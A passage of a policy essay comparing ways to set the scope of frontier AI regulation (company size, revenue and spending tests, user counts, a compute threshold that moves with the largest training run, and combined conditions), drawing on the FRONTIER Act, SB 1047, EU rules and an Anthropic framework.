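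Rules based on **features of the company** could cover powerful models even when they are small. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that rules should apply to companies at the frontier rather than to individual models, and suggests annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A company's security, internal use of AI and treatment of staff who raise concerns affect all its models. A rule for companies would cover a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations, without anyone having to know how much compute was used to train it.

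A proposed California ballot measure uses the same idea. It would create a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state and meet certain thresholds of scale (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

A revenue test and a spending test cover different companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, added a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer itself. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the federal bills, objected that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models without having any obligations under the bill. Such laboratories exist because investors will fund years of research before a company has anything to sell.

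The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by imposing some duties on every developer above 10^26 operations and using company size only to add more. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists the middle tier's figures as $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, and the top tier's as $5 billion and $10 billion. According to the post, the top tier would probably include about five companies. A billion dollars over three years averages $333 million a year, a third of the spending figure in Anthropic's framework, so the middle tier would cover companies much smaller than the five Anthropic has in mind.

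Spending is harder to measure than revenue. Private companies do not publish it, and accountants can record the same chips as an expense this year or as an asset over several years. The bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) counts money spent on AI development however the company accounts for it. This includes spending on security and evaluation, so testing models thoroughly moves a company slightly closer to the next tier. With figures this large, this should have little effect on safety budgets.

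A measure based on company size misses small laboratories with efficient methods. DeepSeek was the usual example in 2025, though nobody outside the company knows what it spent in total. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach carries this risk but makes the rule simpler. It works as long as the richest companies build the most dangerous models, and becomes less effective as the cost of matching those models falls.

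**The number of users** is the right measure for harms that grow with use, such as a fault in a model that thousands of businesses depend on. The EU already treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign of impact. But a model has no users until release, and nobody can count the users of an open model that people run on their own machines. A user count would also miss models that companies keep for themselves, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

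### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A legislature could also keep compute as the measure but let the threshold rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. They expected it to capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to pick out. They expected the number above any fixed threshold to keep rising.

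The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25, between the European and Californian figures. However, the largest run may be undisclosed, and developers would need to know their competitors' totals to work out their own duties. An agency could solve this problem by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing one number each January. A single enormous run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt other developers from the law, which is a more serious problem now that some frontier models take far less compute than the largest ones.

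### Combining measures

Most current proposals use more than one measure, and the effect depends on whether a company must meet all the conditions or only one. SB 1047's cost condition reduced the number of models it covered, while the European Commission's power to designate models makes the EU's top tier larger.

Requiring several conditions narrows a threshold that covers too many companies, while accepting any one of them widens a threshold that misses dangerous models. California's 10^26 threshold misses dangerous models, so requiring another condition on top of it would make that problem worse. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more frontier models, but also companies well behind the frontier. A size test could then exempt the smaller ones. Anthropic's June framework combines the lower threshold with a size test. This combination would suit heavy duties such as independent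 evaluation, which a small company could hardly afford.

For light duties, the size test does more harm than good. A start-up with a model at 2 × 10^26 operations can write a short report, and the state would learn nothing about the model if the law exempted the company. The FRONTIER Act is better structured because it requires every developer above the compute threshold to at least publish a transparency report and report incidents. Its weakness is the threshold itself, which most of this year's Claude models fell below.

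Neither bill's threshold would cover a model like DeepSeek's R1. A power to designate individual models, like the European Commission's, would let regulators cover such a model without setting the threshold so low that it also covered many harmless ones.
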